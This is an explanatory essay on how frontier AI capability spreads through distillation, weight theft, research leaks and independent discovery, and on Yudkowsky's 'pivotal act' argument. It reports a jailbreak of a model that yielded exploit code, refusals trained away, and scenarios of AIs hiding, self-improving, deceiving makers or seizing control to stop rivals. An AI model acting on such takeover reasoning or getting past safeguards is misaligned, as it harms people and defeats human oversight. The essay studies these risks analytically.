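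A likely reason is that the poisoned traces still showed the student methods for solving problems, even though they made it unreliable. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen whichever methods worked. Nobody has shown that this would happen with much larger models, but it would be odd to count on it not happening.

Other methods try to do less damage to the teacher. *DOGe*, as described in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), retrains the teacher's final layer so that its outputs make poor training data. *Hiding in Plain Sight* alters only a few influential parts of each trace, because a copier who notices the tampering can discard the trace. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has produced it. On general-knowledge tests, antidistillation sampling and DOGe lowered the teacher's accuracy, while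 rewriting raised it. The largest gain was 34.7 percent, on a test where rewriting left students at about the level of random guessing. Rewriting looks like the most promising of these methods, but Javaheri and colleagues know of no earlier test of any distillation defence that included reinforcement learning afterwards. *The Distillation Game* also argues for testing against students that adapt to the defence, and concludes that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop".

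### Proving it afterwards

A seller can also mark its model's outputs so that it can detect when another model has been trained on them. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, in a way that changes with the preceding words, and the model picks words from one half slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but a student model trained on enough of this text picks up a slight bias towards the same words, which the seller can test for with the key.

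Even a very weak preference can be detected. Suppose an ordinary model uses the favoured half for 50 percent of its tokens and a suspected copy uses it for 51 percent. In 100,000 tokens, the ordinary model would use the favoured half about 50,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 158. The copy would use it about 51,000 times, more than six standard deviations higher.

But a copier can weaken the mark by having another model reword the text or by mixing in other data. A mark also shows only that the training data included the seller's text, which a developer can pick up innocently because people publish a lot of AI writing on the web. Kimi K3's tendency to call itself Claude is an accidental mark with the same weakness. Marking does little harm to honest customers, though someone with the key could tell that they had used AI.

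Proof of unauthorised distillation is useful mainly to someone who can act on it. Anthropic's terms of service forbid the practice, which gives the company grounds to close accounts and perhaps to sue. Such terms can also stop an honest company from training a competing model on answers it has paid for. But they bind only the account holder, not someone who buys logs of the answers from a stranger. A court order against a company in another country may also be hard to enforce, and if that company has already published its model's weights, awarding damages won't undo the release.

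### Trading usefulness for secrecy

All these defences are difficult because an answer good enough to help a customer is usually good enough to train a student model. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. Leaving out steps makes the proof less useful as training data for someone copying the model, but also less useful to a researcher who wants it for a paper.

How far this holds depends on what the customer is buying. If a company used a superintelligence to design a medicine and sold only the pills, rival chemists could work out the molecule and copy it, but they would learn little about how to find other drugs. Regulators could still run trials to check that the drug was safe and effective without knowing how the AI designed it. Secrecy is less of a problem when outsiders can test a product without understanding it. It would be much more of a problem for a plan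 to reform an economy, for example, because people would want to follow the reasoning before acting on it.

Computer programs are harder to protect, because the code itself shows how to solve the problem. *DistillGuard* compared nine defences and found that removing the reasoning from a teacher model's answers made the student model trained on them worse at mathematics but not at programming. A seller could run the program on its own computers and give customers only the results, but customers could then neither inspect nor adapt the program.

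A yes-or-no answer reveals even less. Each carries at most one bit, so a million of them hold at most 125 kilobytes, about the size of a 20,000-word text file. But a copier who chooses the questions can still use those answers to improve a student model. If the student writes solutions and the teacher only marks them right or wrong, the marks can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers for this purpose. Lambert's doubts about the cost of using the strongest models as graders apply here, and the student must already be able to solve some of the problems. A seller could make this kind of copying harder by answering only a narrow kind of question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour.

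A developer can therefore limit how much others learn from its model's outputs by making the model less useful. Selling medicines and diagnoses would reveal far less to copiers than selling open-ended conversation, but customers could no longer bring their own problems to the model. The developer would also lose that business to any competitor willing to sell full answers, and copiers could then learn from the competitor's model instead.

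## Other ways capability spreads: weights, research and independent discovery

Capability can spread to other developers even if they never see a model's outputs. Someone could steal the weights, employees could leave and take their knowledge with them, and rivals working on the same problems with similar tools could make the same discoveries independently.

### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights is the most complete way to copy it. The thief gets all of the model's capabilities, with no capacity gap, and doesn't have to pay for training. At first, a stolen model also keeps its aims and its trained refusals, which a distilled copy may not. But the thief doesn't get the filters, which run on the developer's computers, and can train the refusals away, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

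In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each could stop. They identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company that one of them runs. Roughly, level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops organised cybercriminals or insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state has made its priority target, according to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to define the requirements for level 5, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

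The leading companies are around level 3. In December 2026, the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at that level or just below it. Reuters could not verify the story, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' defences, said publicly that neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced government hackers, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic said that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level either.

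The remedies are well known, but they slow research. Companies would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive material. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports that Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. It also notes that the Financial Times offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

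### Published weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and released its weights eleven days later. Sharma (2026) says in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that independent measures put K3 within one generation of the leading American models.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that after the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out, people discovered it could produce sexual images of children. The official copy was eventually taken down, but others still circulate. Language models now have dangerous uses too. Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned these into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks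 needed only one click from the victim. The developer of an open-weight model can't see who is misusing it or cut them off.

Published weights also make distillation easier, because a group that could never afford to train a good base model can download one.

### Methods and the people who know them

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND considers a developer's research methods far harder to contain than its weights. A developer can at least list the computers that hold its weights, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and its employees' heads. The report describes 44 ways of obtaining these methods and warns that some methods can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

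AI companies used to publish much of their research. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) thought that advances at the leading companies now reached others mainly when employees changed jobs, but also through leaks and parallel invention. Even if one company keeps its methods secret, others can publish theirs, as DeepSeek did when it described how it trained R1.

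Someone who obtains a method, unlike someone who steals weights, still has to pay for a training run. But the method can improve every model they train, while stolen weights soon fall behind newer models. A method also does not transfer any of the first model's alignment. For example, a better reinforcement learning algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour its user rewards.

### Why old capabilities get cheaper

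Even without leaks, followers would catch up with any fixed level of capability, because training gets cheaper. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. In 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe such changes with two functions. Hardware prices determine how much computing *b* an investment of *i* dollars buys, and algorithms determine how much performance *p* that computing yields:

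*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*)

*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions rise over time, which has two effects. A given level of performance takes less money, so more people can reach it. The researchers call this the *access effect*. A given amount of money also buys more performance, which they call the *performance effect*. Leaders benefit from the performance effect too, so they can stay ahead while their old capabilities spread.

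Their figures allow a rough estimate of how long the spread takes. They report that the computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for the ImageNet task every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every 6.5 months, which agrees well with the fall from $1,000 to $5. If the cost halves every *h* months, and the leader spends *L* dollars while a follower spends *F*, the follower reaches each capability later by

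delay = *h* · log₂(*L*/*F*)

Suppose the leader spends $100 million, which is about what GPT-4 reportedly cost. A company with $10 million would match each of the leader's models about 22 months later, and a group with $100,000 would take almost five and a half years. By the time the $10 million company matches a given model, the leader's $100 million buys training that would have cost $1 billion when the leader built that model.

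The estimate assumes that budgets stay constant and everyone has the same algorithms. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and kept their best methods private, and both lengthen the delay. Theft, open releases and distillation shorten it. The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more computing power hardly improves their results.

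Some dangerous capabilities may have needed little computing from the start. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3. They suggest that similarly specialised models could help someone design a biological weapon. They also doubt that a better model always protects against a worse one, since even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed.

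### The measured lead

Open-weight models offer a way to measure how far behind followers are, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the typical method of measuring the time between an open model's release and the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high on the same index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier.

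Epoch AI has published several estimates based on different tests, including its overall capability index. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another, from the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Tests | Source | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Overall index | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
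| Cybersecurity | UK AI Security Institute, via Semafor | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These lags are about as long as the six months Yudkowsky gave the rival in his sponge example. Anthropic's six-week delay for security would use up about a third of a four-month lead.

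The true lead may well be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public but eight to ten months where they are private. Perhaps developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests, or the questions have found their way into the training data. Leading companies also keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, so the release date of a closed model can be months after the company first had the capability. (Developers of open models may hold some back too.)

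The method also measures only how long open models took to match earlier closed ones. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model, already scored 60 when yaroslavvb compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The 3.4 months don't measure how long an open model would need to reach 60.

Even so, followers are much closer than the cost model predicts. Epoch AI's study of companies trying to keep pace assumed that the leaders had about ten times as much computing power. On the cost trends above, a tenfold difference should produce a delay of 22 months, not four or even ten. Costs may have fallen faster for language models than these trends suggest, since the trends come partly from image recognition, but costs would have to halve about every five weeks for a tenfold gap to produce a four-month delay. It seems more likely that followers are getting help from the leaders' work, through distillation, published research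 and people who change jobs, or using their computing power more efficiently. It isn't possible to tell from these figures which explanation is right.

These comparisons also don't show how close the nearest rival is. The second developer to reach a capability may be another closed company, in which case the lead can be very short.

### When two developers find the same thing

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the work needed by any method must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of later results assumed they were right.

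OpenAI's model produced its refutation on October 16, and a computer check of the proof finished the next day, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). OpenAI published on October 26, after three outside scientists had spent ten days making the proof easier to read. Within hours, Anthropic published its own paper, with computer-checked files. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* describes the two proofs as almost identical.

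The exact date was luck. OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical results a few weeks earlier, and when companies try that many well-known problems, some of their successes will coincide. But both companies probably succeeded in the same season because they had models of similar strength, trained on much the same published mathematics. Neither needed the other's outputs.

Publishing the proofs let anyone use them but did not spread the ability to find such proofs. In an AFP interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Paturi said that releasing a proof does not give people equal access to the tools behind it. Impagliazzo added that human mathematicians share the thinking that led to a solution, which is often worth more than the solution itself, and that the nearest substitute for that thinking is access to the model.

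Seven weeks later, the same two companies announced in their *Joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also tightened security around their most capable models and strengthened safeguards meant to keep their models from helping anyone develop cryptographic attacks.

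A silence like this is likely to be shorter the more rivals there are. If each rival has the same constant chance per month of finding the weakness, and would take two years on average to find it, then with six rivals the first rediscovery comes after four months on average. Every developer who knows then has to keep quiet, and one careless developer is enough to end the secret. In this case, both discoverers were American companies in close contact with the same government. A third might be neither American nor in close contact with that government. According to the joint statement, "American labs are not the only research labs."

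Cryptographers elsewhere also learned from the companies' announcement alone that current models can find a flaw in widely used cryptography, and that the flaw isn't in the newer post-quantum standards. This makes searching for it much more attractive. But saying nothing would have been worse for defenders, because organisations have little reason to rush an expensive change of encryption unless someone tells them why.

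OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that lag holds, open-weight models could match a closed model released in December 2026 by about the middle of 2027. The models that found the weaknesses were unreleased, so followers may need longer. But the companies found the weaknesses some time before December, so defenders have less time than the announcement date suggests. Many other organisations will also take longer than OpenAI and Anthropic to change their systems.

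A government might try to stop the research instead. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their work on cryptography. They appear to be continuing, and their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. The October coincidence supports her argument. A pause would have kept the two companies from learning more without affecting anyone else's chances of discovery, though it would also have left less for a spy to steal.

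### Switching off a model

The US government tried a more direct control on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

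The order showed that a government can turn off a closed model within hours. While it lasted, nobody could copy the two models' answers. But it did not remove the capability that had prompted it. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all of them could do it. One was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an order to Anthropic could not restrict.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls export controls a poor tool for this job. They normally target a particular use, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order cut off a whole class of users from an entire service. Washington has since developed a framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the government has not published it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. Such a review could be especially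 valuable for open-weight models, because a government can do little once they are released. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work for these models if they apply at the right points.

### Controlling chips

Chips are the strongest point of control because they are physical objects, training a leading model takes many thousands of them, and few firms make them. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those. Regulators can also measure computing power before training begins, as Tech Policy Press points out, but they can't measure the dangers of a model that doesn't exist yet.

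US rules have kept the best chips from Chinese buyers for several years, but Chinese companies found they could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this trade. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in one of about twenty other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

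The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Opponents may challenge the rule in court. The agency behind it used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its export regulations (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

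The limit would make it hard to train a large base model on rented chips, but would hardly affect a company that already has a base model and wants to distil a rival's answers into it. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that speed, 750 H100s would need over a year to do 10²⁵ operations, and today's leading models would take longer still. But Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on Gemini's reasoning traces in about seven chip-hours, which is half a minute on 750 chips.

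Better algorithms also weaken any limit on computing. Suppose controls cut a company's computing to a tenth, and the computing needed for a given result halves every nine months. The company could make up the loss through better algorithms alone in about 30 months, so the delay would be substantial but temporary. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further and argue that the United States can't stop leading AI from spreading in this way. They are probably right that it can't be stopped, but Chinese models might be level with American ones by now if their developers had been able to buy as many chips as they wanted.

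Export controls also do nothing about rivals at home. Facebook, Yudkowsky's usual example, can have all the chips it can pay for.

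## Why Yudkowsky proposed the pivotal act

A developer with the first safe superintelligence could slow its rivals by guarding its weights and vetting its customers, and governments could restrict chips, but these measures would only delay the rivals. Yudkowsky's proposal concerns what the developer should do before they catch up. The term "pivotal act" comes from a 2015 entry of that name in Arbital, an online encyclopedia he used to explain AI alignment. In September 2021 he tied the idea to a deadline in a long online conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment. *AGI Ruin* made the fullest version of the argument in June 2022.

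### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". An event that makes a comparably large negative difference is an existential catastrophe. Researchers once used "pivotal" for both, which left them without a word for the positive events alone. By late 2021 they had narrowed the term to events that ensure a good outcome or make one far more likely.

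A pivotal act has to change the outcome largely by itself. This requirement is deliberately strict, because people who want money for an AI project can connect almost anything to the fate of the world. Arbital gives the example of a researcher who wants to study how self-driving vehicles put truckers out of work. The researcher could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Every link may be real, but the study would be only one of thousands of small influences on international relations.

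Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for catastrophic ones, and the dealing continues until an ace appears. If the deck has *r* red aces and *b* black ones, the chance that a red one comes first is

*r* / (*r* + *b*)

however many other cards there are. Those other cards are AIs that play chess, trade shares or answer the phone. Adding some, removing some or dealing 1 percent more slowly leaves the odds unchanged. An event that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal. One that raised it from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome, but Arbital would not call it pivotal. A joker that kept every ace out of the game for good would be enormously important without necessarily being good, since it would rule out the red aces too.

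Arbital also sorts some concrete cases:

| Could be pivotal | Borderline | Not pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Making some people significantly smarter than the smartest people now alive | A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies | Curing cancer |
| An AI that copies human minds into computers and runs them very fast | A widely used gene therapy that raises everyone to an IQ of at least 120 | Proving the Riemann hypothesis |
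| An AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising | | Making a billion dollars on the stock market |
| An AI that builds nanotechnology with a direct route to one of the above | | Self-driving cars that put drivers out of work |

The copied minds are an odd example of a pivotal act, because they would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Arbital describes fifty researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed. In three months, each would have 2,500 years to think, for a total of 125,000 researcher-years, which might be enough to solve alignment before any rival caught up. *AGI Ruin* uses the term more narrowly, for an act that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world.

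The high bar excludes small shifts that would together move the world to a safer state, as a commenter objected under Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. (Critch, another AI researcher, would rather reach the same result through many institutions.) In the card game, forty events worth one percentage point each would raise the share of red aces from 50 to 90 percent, yet none of them would count as pivotal. Another commenter replied, correctly, that complicated plans have more places to fail. Simple plans can fail too, however. The definition is useful for deciding what to work on first, but Yudkowsky needs a separate argument about how little time there is to show that small improvements won't add up in time.

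### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of the definition

One of Arbital's examples has since happened. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had worked out with Claude. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

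Arbital's classification has held up, since the proof did not align any AI or stop anyone from building one. The proof still alarmed Yudkowsky because of what it revealed about the technology. In a reaction reprinted in the blogger Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of 15 percent enriched uranium. Such uranium is not weapons-grade, but it suggests that the same process could produce weapons-grade uranium. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitively tested, including making AI better at making AI. A week before the news, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

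Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. An AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof alone can't show which view is right, but if Yudkowsky's is, the deadline in his argument is closer than most people thought.

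### A deadline set by other developers

In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky described what he thought would happen in the best case, with many social difficulties already solved. For three months to two years, only a very few actors would have AGI, and they could all decide not to scale it up to the point where it destroyed the world. After that, too many others would have the code, and one of them would scale it up that far. For humanity to survive, somebody would have to prevent this while only those few actors had AGI.

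*AGI Ruin* attributes this spread to plentiful chips and published algorithms, which Yudkowsky guessed would let five more actors catch up within two years. Increasingly weak actors, with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power, would follow. If every powerful actor held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

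Yudkowsky also worried that the code for an AGI could be stolen. In 2021 he imagined the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all stealing it. China and Russia might sensibly decide not to run it, but France might give it to three French companies.

Detecting the danger would not remove the deadline either, because people can know that a system is dangerous without knowing how to build an equally powerful one that is safe. If DeepMind could read its AI's internal workings and saw that the AI was planning to kill people, DeepMind could refuse to run it, but Yudkowsky expected that Facebook AI Research would then build its own version two years later.

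Yudkowsky bases the deadline on chips, published research and leaked code. Rivals could also catch up through distillation, by training on the outputs of the leader's AI. Neither the conversation nor *AGI Ruin* makes this argument, but it strengthens the case for a deadline. A developer could stop publishing and lock up its code, but it would still supply training data if it sold its AI's answers. One that kept its AI private and used it for a single act would reveal very little this way. Distillation is therefore a bigger problem for a developer that hopes to make the world safer gradually by letting many people use its system.

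The leader's safety research could also help others build unsafe AI. *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* argues that anyone who works out how to build a controllable superintelligence will have learned how to build an uncontrolled one, which is much easier. A single departing employee or published paper could then spread that knowledge. The argument is plausible if developers add control to an AI that already works, but less so if, as one commenter on the post maintains, they must learn to control a superintelligence before they can get useful work out of it.

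Solving alignment wouldn't remove the deadline, either. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that alignment works and that the first AGIs do what their owners say. As more people acquire one, someone will eventually tell theirs to hide, improve itself and take over. The post suggests that the first to attack would probably win, and that the most ruthless owners would be least likely to wait. One owner with bad intentions would be enough to cause a catastrophe, as one careless laboratory would be in Yudkowsky's argument.

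For today's models, the short lead is the best supported part of the argument. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months on most measures, and OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the same famous conjecture on the same day. At the stage Yudkowsky has in mind, the lead might be longer because the leader could use its AGI to speed up its own research, or shorter if a thief took the weights in the first week. His figure of five actors in two years is a guess, because nobody knows how much computing power it would take to build an AI that can destroy the world.

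### How the risk adds up

Even if each of the later developers is fairly careful, their risks accumulate, and the earlier formula for several developers can be extended to several years. Let *n*ₜ be the number of developers with a dangerous capability in year *t*, and *p*ₜ the probability that any one of them causes a catastrophe that year. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe by year *T* is

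1 − (1 − *p*₁)^*n*₁ × (1 − *p*₂)^*n*₂ × … × (1 − *p*_T)^*n*_T

If each of Yudkowsky's five developers had a 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe per year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent in the first year and 1 − 0.9²⁵ = 93 percent over five years. The table shows how much these probabilities depend on the assumptions.

| Assumption | After one year | After five years |
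|---|---|---|
| Five developers with independent risks of 10% a year | 41% | 93% |
| The same, but in any one year all five succeed or all five fail | 10% | 41% |
| The same, but everyone's yearly risk is either 1% or 19%, with even odds | 35% | 61% |
| The same, but safety methods spread and halve each developer's risk every year | 41% | 63% |
| Five more developers join every year, each with a 10% risk | 41% | over 99.9% |
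| Five more join every year, but everyone's risk halves every year | 41% | 84% |

The second and third rows show the effect of correlation. In the third row, nobody knows whether the methods everyone relies on are sound. The average risk is still 10 percent, but it is concentrated in the cases where the methods are unsound, so the five-year figure falls from 93 to 61 percent.

The spread of safety methods matters more in the long run. In the fourth row, the total levels off at about 64 percent however many years pass, because later years add almost nothing. In general, the probability of catastrophe stays below 100 percent forever only if the sum

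*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + *n*₃*p*₃ + …

has a finite limit. The risk per developer has to fall faster than the number of developers grows. Yudkowsky expects the number to keep growing as AGI gets cheaper, and sees no reason for the risk to fall that fast. A successful pivotal act would avoid the problem by cutting the number of dangerous developers to zero.

The same figures show how risky a pivotal act could be and still be worth attempting, assuming it either causes a catastrophe or permanently ends the danger. It would be safer than waiting five years at any risk below 93 percent on the first row's assumptions, but only below 41 percent on the second row's. This leaves out the possibility that the attempt merely fails and makes everyone else more reckless. These thresholds make Yudkowsky's willingness to accept almost a 50 percent chance of killing a billion people seem less strange. He also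 thinks that anyone who got that far could probably bring the risk below 5 percent with slightly more effort.

Yudkowsky's own estimate of the danger is much higher than 10 percent. He believes that an AGI built with current techniques and scaled up far enough would almost certainly kill everyone. If he is right, one careless rival is enough to cause the catastrophe, and it hardly matters whether the developers' risks are correlated. The accumulation argument is more useful for persuading people who think each developer will probably be careful.

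### "Burn all GPUs"

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips that train and run most AI. Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to build self-replicating nanomachines and release them into the open air to melt every GPU in the world and nothing else.

Yudkowsky does not propose actually destroying the world's GPUs. The machines would have to find chips all over the world without harming anything else, which would make the task needlessly difficult to align. In 2021 he told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, which he didn't name, that would be easier to align but just as politically unacceptable. He uses the GPU example to show roughly how powerful an AI would have to be, and when someone is outraged, he can reply that he has no such plan. In *AGI Ruin* he called it a "mild overestimate" of the power required, and pointed out that otherwise it would be the smallest act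 that works and he would have to defend it.

Yudkowsky also said, in the comments under Critch's post, that he had chosen the example to be frank about how frightening such acts are. Vaguer proposals can sound gentler only because nobody has specified who would enforce them or how.

Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment proposals. He asks whether a proposed method could align an AI that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He finds that many clever proposals fail, either because the resulting AI would be too weak or because an AI that strong would be hard to align with that method.

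Melting the chips once would not be enough, because factories could make more. The machines would have to keep finding and melting new chips for years, or their owners would have to use the delay to solve alignment or find some other lasting remedy. The hope, according to Arbital, is that an AI would need to prevent hostile superintelligences only temporarily. But someone would have to decide when to stop, and would hold great power until then.

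A commenter under Critch's post suggested a less destructive pivotal act. An AGI would make detailed emulations of human brains, and its owners would run thousands of very fast copies of their best thinkers. The copies would track AI projects around the world and intervene only when something dangerous was about to happen. This would spare most of the world's computers, but it still requires building an AI that can do extraordinary science and then monitoring every other developer.

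If progress is slow, the first AGI may not be able to build nanomachines or emulate brains. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expects that the AGI would instead have to break into rivals' computers, sabotage their projects and then monitor everyone to prevent new ones. Such an attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. One commenter saw a contradiction, arguing that if whoever attacks first will probably win, a pivotal act should be feasible because it would be the first attack. The post's author replied that a successful attack could still be very bloody, and that decent people might delay until a worse person acted.

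### Why the AI would be dangerous

An AI strong enough for any of these acts would also be strong enough to kill everyone if it had the wrong aims. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its design actively prevents a meltdown. The AI's builders couldn't make it safe by removing the dangerous skills, because the skills needed for the act would carry over to dangerous uses, just as an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

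Developers also couldn't train the AI by having it practise the real task. They can let an AI play millions of games of Go, but they can't let one try a million times to build nanotechnology, and people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all GPUs. The AI would have to learn on safe problems that it could practise many times, then apply its skills to a dangerous and unfamiliar one. Its good behaviour would also have to carry over on the first try. Yudkowsky expects skills to carry over more reliably than good behaviour, because an AI can correct its false beliefs by comparing its predictions with what happens, but doing so doesn't correct its aims.

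He therefore wanted the least dangerous act that would still work. When Ngo suggested having an AI make faster progress on alignment than people can, Yudkowsky answered that this would be riskier than having it engineer nanomachines, because alignment research would require it to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Both skills would help it escape or deceive its makers. He imagined that a workable system would spend 98 percent of its effort avoiding thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need, and the other 2 percent thinking safely about the one dangerous topic it did need.

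### Whether a weak pivotal act exists

All of this would be unnecessary if a harmless AI could perform a pivotal act. A system is *passively safe* if it is too weak to do great harm, whatever its aims, and a *weak pivotal act* is one that a passively safe system could perform. Yudkowsky says that no weak pivotal acts exist.

Yudkowsky argues that people can't stop dangerous AI without an AGI, because some of the developers they would have to stop don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are. To win, they need an AI that can work out things they can't, and he thinks a weak AI couldn't do that. In 2022 he mocked the idea of improving public debate by having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which he thought would be cool but wouldn't stop Facebook from building dangerous AI.

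Arbital describes an AI confined to proving theorems that people have chosen in advance. A program checks each proof and then deletes it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Such an AI could hardly harm anyone, but nobody knows of a theorem that would save the world. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if anyone found a pivotal act for a theorem-proving AI, it would immediately become the most important line of research. Since September 2026, AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems, yet the race to build stronger systems continues, which offers some support for the view that proving theorems isn't enough.

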